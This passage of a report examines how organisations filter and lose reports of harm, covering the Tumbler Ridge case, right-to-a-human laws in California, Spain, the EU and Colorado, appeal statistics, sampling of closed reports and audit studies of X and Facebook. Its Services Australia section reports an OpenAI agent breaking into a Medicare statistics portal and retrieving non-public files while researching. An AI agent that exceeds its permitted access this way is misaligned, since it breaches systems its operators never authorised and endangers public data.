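These are allegations, and the province's claim that one phone call could have prevented the shooting is hard to test because it depends on what the police would have found and been able to do. Altman has apologised for not alerting them. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI gave the chat logs to the police after the shooting but refused to show them to the province. Without the logs, the province can't check whether the reviewers judged the danger correctly.

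### An email to Services Australia

In the second case, OpenAI had to warn an organisation about what OpenAI's own software had done. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

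Documents released in parliament give a timeline of the warning. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Staff did not reach the email until 2.12pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, because they checked the inbox once a day, not because an AI filter had blocked it.

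By then it was Friday afternoon, and staff began validating the report on Monday. They confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September, rated its impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline at 6pm. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
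| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| Email unread in the inbox | About 1.5 days |
| From the first reading until the prime minister's office knew | About 8 days |

The inbox therefore accounts for less than 2% of the three months between the break-in and the prime minister's office learning of it. OpenAI's delay after it knew was about 20 times as long. (Press accounts give 84 days from break-in to email because they count from 18 June, the date in the US.)

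OpenAI said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, in Information Age, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that this was wrong and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The case for waiting was much weaker here than in Tumbler Ridge, because an early warning to Services Australia would not have exposed any innocent user to the police. The agency would have had to do some checking, and OpenAI would have faced some embarrassment. R is therefore low, and under the threshold rule even a fairly uncertain suspicion is worth passing on.

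OpenAI could also have chosen a better route. It notified the government only by emailing a public address, although the email offered a briefing and evidence. Kwon told the inquiry that a company should go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of government know. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the break-in.

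The agency's own delay was short but could have caused harm. The portal stayed online for more than five days after the email, and in that time anyone else who found the same hole might have used it. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff could manage the inbox better and said that it was prone to hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Automated triage would suit such an inbox, and could have alerted someone within minutes. But a filter trained on those hoaxes might also have closed this email, because a message in the middle of the night saying that an AI model had found a way to run instructions on a government server would have looked a lot like a hoax.

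A safer design would use software only to move reports up the queue. The software could check that an email came from the company named in it and ring the duty officer if the email described access to a server, while staff still read everything else in the daily sweep. Services Australia already had security analysts working around the clock, so it wouldn't have needed a new night shift. Other organisations may need a similar system, because OpenAI has notified more than 100 of them worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

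## Legal rights to reach a person and to appeal

In most of the channels described so far, the organisation alone decided whether a person would read a report. Some laws now restrict that choice by creating rights to speak to a person, to have a person review a decision, and to have a rejected report reconsidered. All three rights bring a human into an automated process, but they belong to different people and apply at different points, so a company can owe someone one of them and not the others.

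### Speaking to a person in California

Citizens Advice wants a "right to talk to a human" in the UK, and California passed one that became law on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The text has no start date, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's default rule for new statutes.

The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. During regular business hours, they must let customers ask for a person on every platform where they offer customer service, using ordinary commands, menu choices or speech. Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. After she reaches someone, no single hold should last more than 15 minutes, and her total wait should stay under an hour.

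The law has wide exemptions. It exempts hospitals for nearly everything to do with care and billing, and credit reporting agencies, which people contact about identity theft. Phone and water companies are exempt if they comply with the state's existing service rules. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also exempts free services and services with a free version and a paid upgrade, so most social networks appear to be exempt. ChatGPT may be too, in which case the law wouldn't help the users who told the FTC they couldn't reach OpenAI.

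Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a violation. If each one does, failing 1,000 customers could cost a company nearly $10 million. If a whole year of failures counts as one violation, the company would pay at most $5,000, or 0.001% of revenue for the smallest business covered. A business also meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

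### The objections from business

The limit was five minutes when the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced the bill in January. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that a fixed limit does not account for swings in demand.

Suppose a company has 100 agents who can each take six calls an hour, and 1,500 customers ask for a person in one hour. The agents can help only 600 of them in that hour, so the last caller waits an hour and a half. Cutting that wait to 15 minutes would take 200 agents, many of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day.

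The appointment option largely resolves this objection, because the 100 agents can work through the backlog later. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other events outside the company's control. But the same option weakens the right for urgent reports, because the law doesn't require a company to connect a fraud victim before someone with a question about a voucher.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. In May, CalChamber (2026) warned of significant operating and compliance costs and worse service. By June it had won clearer definitions, and its remaining concern was that companies without a phone line would have to open one. The final law exempts a company that has no phone service on 1 January 2027 from this requirement, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. A company that closed its phone line in December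 2026 would apparently not have to reopen it.

California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for senators voting on the bill, that "everybody hates" chatbots. They accepted that a bot saves the company money, but argued that it shifts some of the burden to customers, who lose time on problems a person could fix in five minutes. The analysis doesn't estimate the savings or the lost time. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a trade union with its own reasons for wanting companies to keep call-centre staff.

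The analysis also cites one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of all respondents, said they would wait 11 minutes or more, so many people might hang up well before the wait reaches the legal limit.

InternetWorks, a trade group for online companies, told the committee that offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide staff for all users. Companies might then drop the chatbot and rely on help pages. The group also argued that the time limits would push agents to value speed over solving the problem. The limits apply only to waiting, but they still put pressure on agents to keep conversations short, because a long call about suspected abuse keeps the next caller on hold.

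Revisions to the bill removed two useful requirements. One version, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1609*, would have made companies tell customers their likely wait. In the experiments by Kagan and colleagues, information of this kind made people more willing to use a bot. An earlier version would have required a process for complaints about failing to reach an agent, which would have given companies a record of people who tried and gave up.

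### The same right in Europe

Spain passed a broader customer-service law, Law 10/2025, in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It bans using an automated system as the only means of customer service and sets a general deadline of 15 working days for resolving complaints. California's AB 1609 gives customers no right to an answer by any particular date, even if they reach someone quickly.

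EU law has two narrower versions of the right to reach a person. Since June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has let people buying financial services at a distance ask for a person if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. This right applies before the contract and, "in justified cases", after it. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to give users a point of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools.

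| Law | Who can use it | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Customers of businesses with revenue over $500 million | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Customers of large companies and of basic services such as energy | On average, 95% of calls answered within three minutes | Up to €100,000 in serious cases |
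| EU, distance financial services | Consumers buying the service | No fixed time | Set by each country |
| EU, DSA Article 12 | Users of online services | "Rapidly", with no fixed time | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Online shops in the EU must also generally give customers a way to contact them. In a 2019 case about Amazon, the Court of Justice held that a shop doesn't have to offer a phone number if it provides another direct and efficient way to communicate, such as an instant chat or a call-back. The ruling didn't decide whether a chatbot with no staff behind it would be enough. A bot that can't answer an unusual question or pass it on would be hard to call efficient, but a company could point out that the Court left it free to choose the technology.

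### Reaching a person who can't help

Suppose the daughter in the invented example and her bank were in California. She writes on a Saturday evening, when the bank's customer service may well be closed, so the right might not apply until Monday. If she asked for a person on a Friday afternoon, the bank could offer her an appointment on Monday afternoon, and the carer could use the cash machine all weekend.

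Someone who has just typed that a carer is stealing from her mother might reasonably assume that the bank will pass the report on, but under this law the bank owes her nothing unless she asks.

The law requires only that the agent provide customer service. He doesn't need authority over accounts or training in financial abuse. He might answer in nine minutes, explain that he can't discuss her mother's account, and end the call. The bank would have complied and would record the call as answered well within the limit, but nobody with the power to act would have heard about the carer.

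The EU's financial services rule doesn't help the daughter either, because she isn't buying anything, and if her mother opened the account in a branch years ago, there was no distance contract.

### Having a person review a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. The company normally has a month to respond. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

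The Court of Justice read the article broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an urgency score that determines whether staff read a report might count as an automated decision, even though a person is nominally in charge of the queue.

For most complaints, the significant effect is the harder condition to meet. Refusing someone a loan clearly has a significant effect, while closing a complaint about a late parcel does not. Reports of harm fall somewhere in between. Closing a report from a woman whose former partner is threatening her could affect her very seriously, but the company might argue that the man caused the harm and the filter only failed to prevent it.

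A company can also avoid the article by having a person take part in each decision. European data protection authorities don't accept a token click as human involvement, but an outsider would struggle to show that a reviewer who approves 300 closures an hour isn't really considering them.

Colorado's law defines human review much more precisely. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Under these rules, the Spanish police officers who rarely changed a VioGén grade would have had to consider the available evidence before accepting the grade.

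Consumers have this right when they suffer an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, in one of seven areas that include lending, housing, health care and public benefits. It applies only if software materially influenced the decision. The company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it, and must then offer human review on request "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law sets no deadline for the review itself.

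Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, which carry civil penalties of up to $20,000 each under Colorado's consumer protection law. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

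The law replaces a broader one from 2024 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI was pending in May and could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Why many complaints fall outside both laws

Colorado's list of excluded decisions includes "customer service triage", "administrative routing", content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. This is sensible, because having to explain every misrouted message could leave a company less time to handle complaints.

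The exclusion for triage applies only to routine steps that don't materially influence someone's access to a service. The law might still cover a filter that closed a borrower's hardship application, like those Westpac lost, because the borrower was asking for different terms on her own loan. The daughter, however, isn't asking for anything for herself. If a classifier labels her message "card query" and closes it, Colorado's right to review doesn't apply, because she hasn't lost a loan, a home or a benefit.

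Her mother has a better argument under the GDPR, because a decision not to look into the withdrawals could cost her a great deal of money. But she doesn't know that her daughter sent the message or that software closed it, so she has no reason to contest the decision. Both laws protect the people an organisation makes decisions about, but a person who reports harm is often asking the organisation to do something about someone else.

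### Challenging a refusal to act

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act cover people who report on someone else's behalf. Under Article 20, anyone who sends a platform a notice of illegal content can complain to the platform about its decision on that notice, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. A user whose post the platform removed has the same right. Small platforms are generally exempt.

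The Digital Services Act requires the platform to handle the complaint in a "timely" way but sets no fixed number of days. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which can't be made solely by automated means. Fines for breaking the act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

However, a supervision requirement still allows a good deal of automation. A platform could have a language model draft every answer and ask staff to approve them in batches, though it would have to persuade a regulator that the staff had some real part in the result. Colorado's definition would be harder to satisfy this way because it requires the reviewer to look at primary evidence.

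Article 20 also applies only if the platform has made a decision. Article 16 requires platforms to decide on the notices they receive, so letting one expire unread would break that rule. But the sender of an expired notice might have no decision to complain about, and she may not know it expired.

Article 21 also lets a user who disagrees with the platform go to any outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the result.

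### How often an outside body disagrees

Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year covered by its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) and could accept about 12,400 of them. By the end of March 2026, it had made over 10,200 decisions, taking an average of 65 days each.

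| What the user challenged | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left up content the user reported | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

(The 5,000 is roughly what remains of the total number of default decisions after subtracting the other two rows.)

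When a platform didn't provide the content, the Centre found for the user without seeing it. These default decisions made up 72% of all decisions. The Centre says that users who receive one are often frustrated, even though they formally won. It also doesn't consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions. In about one in six decisions, the Centre reviewed the content and overruled the platform.

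People who had reported content were more likely than the others to get a real review, because the Centre can open a public post through the link the user supplies, even if the platform sends nothing. It cannot open a post that the platform has removed. It also cannot open private messages, so reviewing a threat sent in one depends entirely on the platform's cooperation.

The 63% overstates how often platforms are wrong, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose a platform refuses to act on a million reports, wrongly in 20,000 cases (2%). If one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals, and one in 1,000 of the others does, the dispute body gets 2,000 good cases and 980 weak ones. It then overrules the platform in 67% of the cases it hears, and 18,000 wrong refusals never reach it.

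About two-thirds of the Centre's rulings on content that platforms had left up concerned hate speech, and it overruled the platform in 70% of those. It also overruled the platform in 36 of 45 fraud and scam cases (80%), but 45 cases in a year is a tiny number compared with the valid scam reports that Meta's own staff thought the company was dismissing in 2023. Some people with a fraud problem can't use the Centre, because it doesn't accept disputes about impersonation or hacked accounts.

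### The Oversight Board on Meta's bans and appeals

In January 2026, Meta asked the Oversight Board to review its permanent ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the account posted the five items in question between December 2024 and July 2025. Two of them showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

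The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, upheld the ban but criticized how long threats against a journalist had stayed up. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. After they first escalated the matter, Meta removed a post that insulted her but not the two that threatened her life. It found those only after a second escalation. The Board wrote that anyone without such connections "would be faced with no recourse".

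This is stronger evidence than the Axios reporter's experience with hateful comments, because the Board could question Meta, and Meta answered all its questions. It is still only one case, and Meta chose it. But a bullseye over a named person's face is about as clear as a threat can be, and the account had already broken Meta's rules many times that year. If Meta was slow to review those posts, it could easily miss a threat that takes some context to understand.

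The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost their accounts. Many didn't understand why or thought the reason was wrong, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Others had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, and still got no meaningful help. The Board called many of these comments anecdotal, and people who write in about a ban are unlikely to be typical of banned users.

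The Board's main point about appeals was that an appeal isn't effective if it just runs "the same decision through the same automated process." It wants users to be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, and people to review borderline cases first. Written reasons help even if software does the review, because they give it new information. The Board was writing about account bans, but the same would be true of appeals by people whose reports Meta rejected.

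Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued industry-wide principles instead of formal recommendations, so Meta has nothing specific to accept or reject. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing it, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta had already agreed to carry out the Board's ruling, but this required no change because the ruling upheld the ban.

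### An appeal about the wrong question

The DSA's right to complain doesn't cover a bank's own chat window, so the daughter can't use it against the bank. But suppose she lives in the EU and the carer finds clients through a Facebook post. The daughter reports the post as fraud, and Facebook leaves it up.

She can complain to Facebook under Article 20, and a member of staff reads her complaint. He sees an ordinary offer of home care at a reasonable price, with nothing false in it, so he rejects the complaint and tells her about the outside dispute bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, judges content by the platform's own rules. If she had reported the post under those rules, the Centre could take her case for free and decide it in about two months, probably in Facebook's favour, since the post doesn't break them. If she had reported it as illegal, she would need to find another body.

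By then, several people would have read that a carer was taking £300 at a time from an elderly woman's account. Each would have decided whether the post should stay up, as the law required, but Articles 20 and 21 would not have obliged any of them to tell the woman's bank.

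## How to find out what a filter discards

Few people appeal when a filter closes their report, so an organisation that wants to know how many serious reports it is losing has to read some of the closed ones. Outsiders can't see those, so they have to submit test reports or work from what companies publish.

### Keeping every closed report

The organisation first has to keep each closed report, along with the filter's score, the threshold at the time and the software version. When staff find a missed report, these details help them work out why the filter closed it and check whether a newer version would do the same.

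The archive should include reports that expired in a queue and reports that software merged with others. A daily count helps to find reports that disappear before they reach the archive. If 3,300 reports arrive and staff can account for only 3,290 as passed, closed or waiting, ten are missing. Westpac had a list of missing hardship forms and still lost them, so the count is useful only if someone is responsible for finding the missing reports.

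An archive of reports is sensitive because it holds accounts of abuse and the names of people who may have done nothing wrong. The organisation can limit who can open it and delete reports after a fixed period, such as a year. Deleting reports as soon as a case is closed would protect privacy better, but it would destroy the evidence of the filter's mistakes.

### Reading a random sample

The platform in the threshold example closes 78,500 reports a month, including 100 serious ones that its staff don't know about. Suppose staff read 3,000 of the closed reports, chosen at random. The sample would contain 3.8 serious reports on average, so staff could easily find four. Four in 3,000 scales up to about 105 in 78,500, which is close to the actual 100.

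Staff can't count on being that close, because chance has a large effect when the numbers are so small. If they find four serious reports in the sample, they can be 95% confident that the filter missed between 29 and 268. If the true number were 29, only about one sample in 40 would contain four or more, and if it were 268, only about one in 40 would contain four or fewer.

A sample may contain no serious reports even if the filter discarded some. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of n reports contains no serious ones, the true rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, or about 79 of the 78,500 reports.

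| Serious reports found in the sample | Best estimate of the number missed | Plausible range | Filter's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 | 29 to 268 | 88% to 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 79 | 96% to 100% |

(The last column uses the 1,900 serious reports that the filter passed.)

These ranges are wide, but they are far better than the estimate the platform would get by checking only the reports its staff had read, which would put the filter's sensitivity at 100%. At $4 a review, the sample costs $12,000 a month, compared with the $86,000 the platform spends reading what the filter passes. Repeating the sample each month narrows the range. After four months, staff will have read 12,000 closed reports and might have found 15 serious ones. That would put the average number of serious reports closed each month between about 55 and 162, provided that neither the filter nor the reports had changed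 much.

Sampling closed messages measures how many reports of harm the filter discards, but does little to reduce that number. In the invented bank example, if the filter closes the daughter's message, it has about a 4% chance of being sampled. Staff should still read sampled messages within days of closure, while they can help the people involved, so reviewing about 700 messages each week is better than reviewing the sample quarterly.

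The people who read the sample also make mistakes. If they overlook half of the serious reports, the estimate will be half what it should be. A supervisor can check for this by slipping in old reports that staff have already confirmed as serious. Marking harmless reports as serious matters just as much. A reviewer who does this to one harmless report in 1,000 will add three false cases to a sample with about four real ones. Having a second person check everything marked serious takes little time, because there are so few such reports.

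### Rare harms and neglected groups

Suppose five of the 100 missed reports are threats to someone's life. A random sample of 3,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read roughly 35,000 reports, nearly half of everything the filter closed.

Staff can find such threats with less work by searching where they are likely to be. They could read closed reports that mention a weapon, a home address or a former partner, and those from people who have reported the same person before. They could also read more of the reports that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. But they would find only the kinds of threat they thought to look for, and some of the filter's worst mistakes may have very low scores, so these searches should supplement the random sample.

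Groups that the filter serves badly also need samples of their own. In the earlier example, the filter misses 43 serious reports in a language it has rarely seen and 57 in all the others. If 4,000 of the closed reports are in that language, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of them and perhaps one or two of the misses. Staff could instead read 1,000 reports in that language and 3,000 of the rest:

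| | Closed | Read | Serious reports found | Reports each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare language | 4,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 44 |
| All others | 74,500 | 3,000 | 2 | 24.8 | 50 |

The estimated total is 94. If staff forgot that they had deliberately read more in one language and scaled up 13 in 4,000, they would get 255. The estimate for the rare language alone could be from roughly 20 to 80, which is precise enough to show that the filter works much worse for speakers of that language.

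### Following up abandoned conversations

An archive of closed reports doesn't include people who left a chatbot before it recorded a report. In the containment-rate example, 3,500 of 10,000 chats ended that way, and 70 of those people were reporting harm. A reviewer who read 500 of the 3,500 transcripts, chosen at random, would find about ten such people and could estimate that there were between 35 and 130 in all. A small sample is enough here because reports of harm are much more common in these chats than among the closed reports.

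Some people leave the chat before saying what is wrong, so their transcripts don't show why they came. The organisation can send a sample of them a short message asking whether they still need help. The message shouldn't mention the subject of the chat, because a violent partner might see it.

Many of the people contacted won't reply, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose 150 of 500 people reply, and three of them had been trying to report harm. If the other 350 are similar, ten of the 500 had been trying to report harm. If people in trouble are less likely to reply, and the rate among the other 350 is twice as high, the total is 17. Publishing the response rate lets readers judge how much the missing replies could change the estimate.

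### An audit study of X

Sampling can't reveal that nobody finds the reporting button. An organisation can test the whole route by sending invented reports through its own channel, and researchers can do the same from outside. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit study of this kind on X, formerly Twitter.

A victim of intimate-image abuse could report a picture to X in two ways. She could report it for breaking X's rule against sharing nudity without consent. If she owned the copyright, perhaps because she had taken the picture herself, she could instead report it as copyright infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, requires platforms to remove copied material promptly after a valid notice. At the time, no comparable federal law required them to remove intimate images.

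The researchers used AI to create nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They set up ten new accounts and posted all five pictures from each account, for a total of 50 posts. They then reported the posts from five accounts as nudity without consent and the posts from the other five as copyright infringement, with a separate form for each post. Five more accounts, each posing as one of the women, sent the reports.

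X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In the nudity group, X removed no images in three weeks, did not respond to the reports and took no action against the accounts.

X took down all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals weren't independent, and it is safer to count them as five decisions. Even then, five out of five in one group and none out of five in the other would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

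### Legal pressure or missing information?

X removed the pictures within a day only when they were reported for copyright. The pictures were the same in both groups, so X could have removed the others just as quickly. Qiwei and colleagues conclude that X did this only for the copyright reports because they were backed by a federal law. This is probably right, but the reports also differed in other ways.

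The copyright reports contained more information than the nudity reports. In a preliminary test, X replied to a short copyright message by asking for more, so the researchers added the legal statements it needed. The copyright form also required a link to the original picture, which a reviewer could compare with the posted one. X allows consensual adult content, and the posts carried ordinary pornography hashtags, so a nudity report depended largely on the sender's claim that the picture was posted without consent.

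The nudity form also listed official identification as a requirement, and an invented woman has no genuine ID. If X checked identities, the check could have stopped these reports. That would still be a poor way to run a channel, since a real victim who failed the check would presumably also get no response.

The audit can't show whether automation was to blame. Software might have closed the nudity reports, they might have sat in a queue, or a reviewer might have opened them and done nothing. All three look the same to the sender. The quick batch removals don't show whether automation was involved either, because a person or a program could have grouped similar cases.

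An outside body that can question the company sometimes learns more than an audit would. The Oversight Board (2026) examined a Facebook post about a conflict. The post had more than 700,000 views, and several commenters had identified it as AI-generated. Six users had reported it, and the Board found that Meta hadn't reviewed it. An audit would have recorded only that the reports led to no action. Meta later decided that the post didn't break its misinformation rule, so leaving it up was correct under that rule, although nobody had checked. But when the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them for inauthentic behaviour and removed the page.

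### Ethics, and whether the result still holds

The researchers' university classified the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. Qiwei and colleagues say this shows the limits of relying on ethics boards. They took their own precautions, using facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces in their images didn't match real people. They didn't promote the posts, which got about eight views each. They also avoided Reddit, where volunteer moderators would have had to look at the images.

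Some objections to the study remain. The researchers filed legal notices in the names of invented people, and the model they used may have been trained on pictures of people who never consented. They also took up some of X's reviewing time, although their 25 notices were only about 0.017% of the 150,000 or more copyright reports X receives in a year. The study seems justified at this scale, given what it found.

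Tests of a fraud desk or a police line need more care, because staff might neglect a real victim to deal with an invented one. Someone senior should know about the test in advance and be able to stop it before anyone acts on the report.

The result describes X in 2024 and may no longer hold. Since May 2026, federal law has also backed nudity reports, through the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule. If legal pressure explains the 2024 result, a repeat of the audit should find fast removals in both groups. If the repeat didn't find them, weak enforcement or the differences between the forms would become more likely explanations.

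### Ten pages on Facebook

*Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Facebook accounts devoted to AI-generated videos of older coaches touching young female athletes sexually. Harrison Dupré's team at the news site Futurism tested what would happen if an ordinary user reported them. According to *Meta left AI videos of athlete abuse up after user reports* (Taylor), the team used a personal account to report ten pages. A week later, Facebook told them that eight broke no rules and would stay up. The other two had disappeared, and the team couldn't find out why.

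The journalists then sent Meta their list, and Meta removed the remaining pages. Facebook sent new notices reversing several of its earlier findings. Meta admitted mistakes but maintained that it moderates proactively. Meanwhile, Harrison Dupré kept seeing similar pages in her recommendations.

Ten reports are too few to estimate Facebook's error rate. Eight errors in a random sample of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The team also chose pages that it thought clearly broke the rules, so the sample wasn't random. All ten reports were of the same type and came from one account, so a single faulty rule or classifier could have caused every mistake.

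The test does support the narrower conclusion that Facebook's ordinary reporting route cleared several pages that Meta itself found in breach once journalists asked. A disagreement between Meta and its critics about what the rules should allow can't explain this. The test doesn't show whether software or a person cleared the pages the first time.

5Rights, a children's rights charity, describes a similar case on Instagram, in which investigators reported four accounts over AI-generated sexual images of children. Meta did not act until the police made a formal inquiry several months later. When CBS News asked Meta about advertisements for apps that create fake nudes, Meta removed the ads CBS had flagged, but CBS then found others still running. These cases fit a pattern in which Meta responds to outsiders with influence, but they are also more likely to become news than cases in which Meta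 promptly removes what is reported.

### What public data can show

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a record of each restriction on content or users to a public database, and to publish reports with moderation totals. The reports have followed a common format since the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the database records with the reports for eight large platforms, using 630 million records from that period.

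The totals should roughly agree, but many don't. The table gives the number of actions platforms took after Article 16 notices of illegal content, excluding notices from trusted flaggers.

| Platform | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 |
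| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None | 388,095 |

Snapchat's database total is nearly 600 times the figure in its report. Labelling may explain part of X's gap, because X submitted about 220,000 records without specifying what kind of notice had prompted them. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right in each case. The platforms may have counted different things, used different dates or made errors.

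The data on automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X dealt with practically all of that content on the day it was posted.

Platforms also had to publish the accuracy of their moderation software. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content. Taken literally, that recall means the software found only 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements, so it may have calculated the two recall figures differently. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, and 52% recall. All these figures are for software that looks for harmful posts, so they don't show how often filters on user reports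 make mistakes.

The database covers only restrictions, which is its biggest gap for anyone studying filters. When a platform closes a notice and leaves the post up, it makes no entry. The platforms' own reports give the number of notices received, so a researcher can subtract those that led to action. But the result is inexact because one notice can cover several posts, and it combines correct refusals, wrong refusals and notices that nobody read.

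### Figures a channel should publish

A published number is of little use if outsiders can't tell what the company counted. Each figure below therefore needs a written definition, and ideally an outside auditor should be able to recalculate it from the original records. A company could still manipulate any of these figures.

| Figure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|
| Reports received, and how many it passed on, merged, closed or let expire | Not counting a message as a report until it gets past the chatbot |
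| Share of reports closed without a person reading them | Having staff approve closures in bulk and counting those as read |
| Estimated number of serious reports missed, with the sample size and range | Defining "serious" narrowly, or reading so few reports that none turn up |
| Estimated misses by language and type of harm | Combining small groups until the differences disappear |
| Share of chatbot conversations abandoned, with the results of follow-up | Counting everyone who leaves without complaining as satisfied |
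| Time until a person first reads a report, for the median and the slowest tenth | Leaving out reports that nobody ever read |
| Share of refusals reversed on appeal, with the number of appeals | Running appeals through the same software |

Publishing the figures together makes some of these tricks easier to spot. Suppose a company's staff read 80 of 100 reports within a day and the other 20 after a month. If the company starts closing those 20 unread, the longest wait for a report to be read falls from a month to a day, but the share of reports closed unread rises from zero to 20%.

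## Who is responsible for a report nobody read

Published figures can show that a channel loses serious reports, but someone still has to answer for the loss. An organisation is accountable if it has to explain what happened to a report and faces some consequence if the report is mishandled. A filter can weaken accountability by letting the organisation say it never knew about the harm, and by improving its statistics because fewer people complain. It can also leave a junior employee or nobody to take the blame, and people who get no answer may stop reporting.

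### When a notice counts as knowledge

In the New Zealand case described at the start, the bank owed its customer only the money he lost after his daughter's warning. Under many liability rules, an organisation similarly isn't responsible for harm it had no reason to suspect, but may become responsible once someone tells it. Filters complicate these rules because an organisation's computers can receive a warning that never reaches anyone who works there.

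Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, has a version of this rule. A hosting service isn't liable for what its users post as long as it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to keep the exemption.

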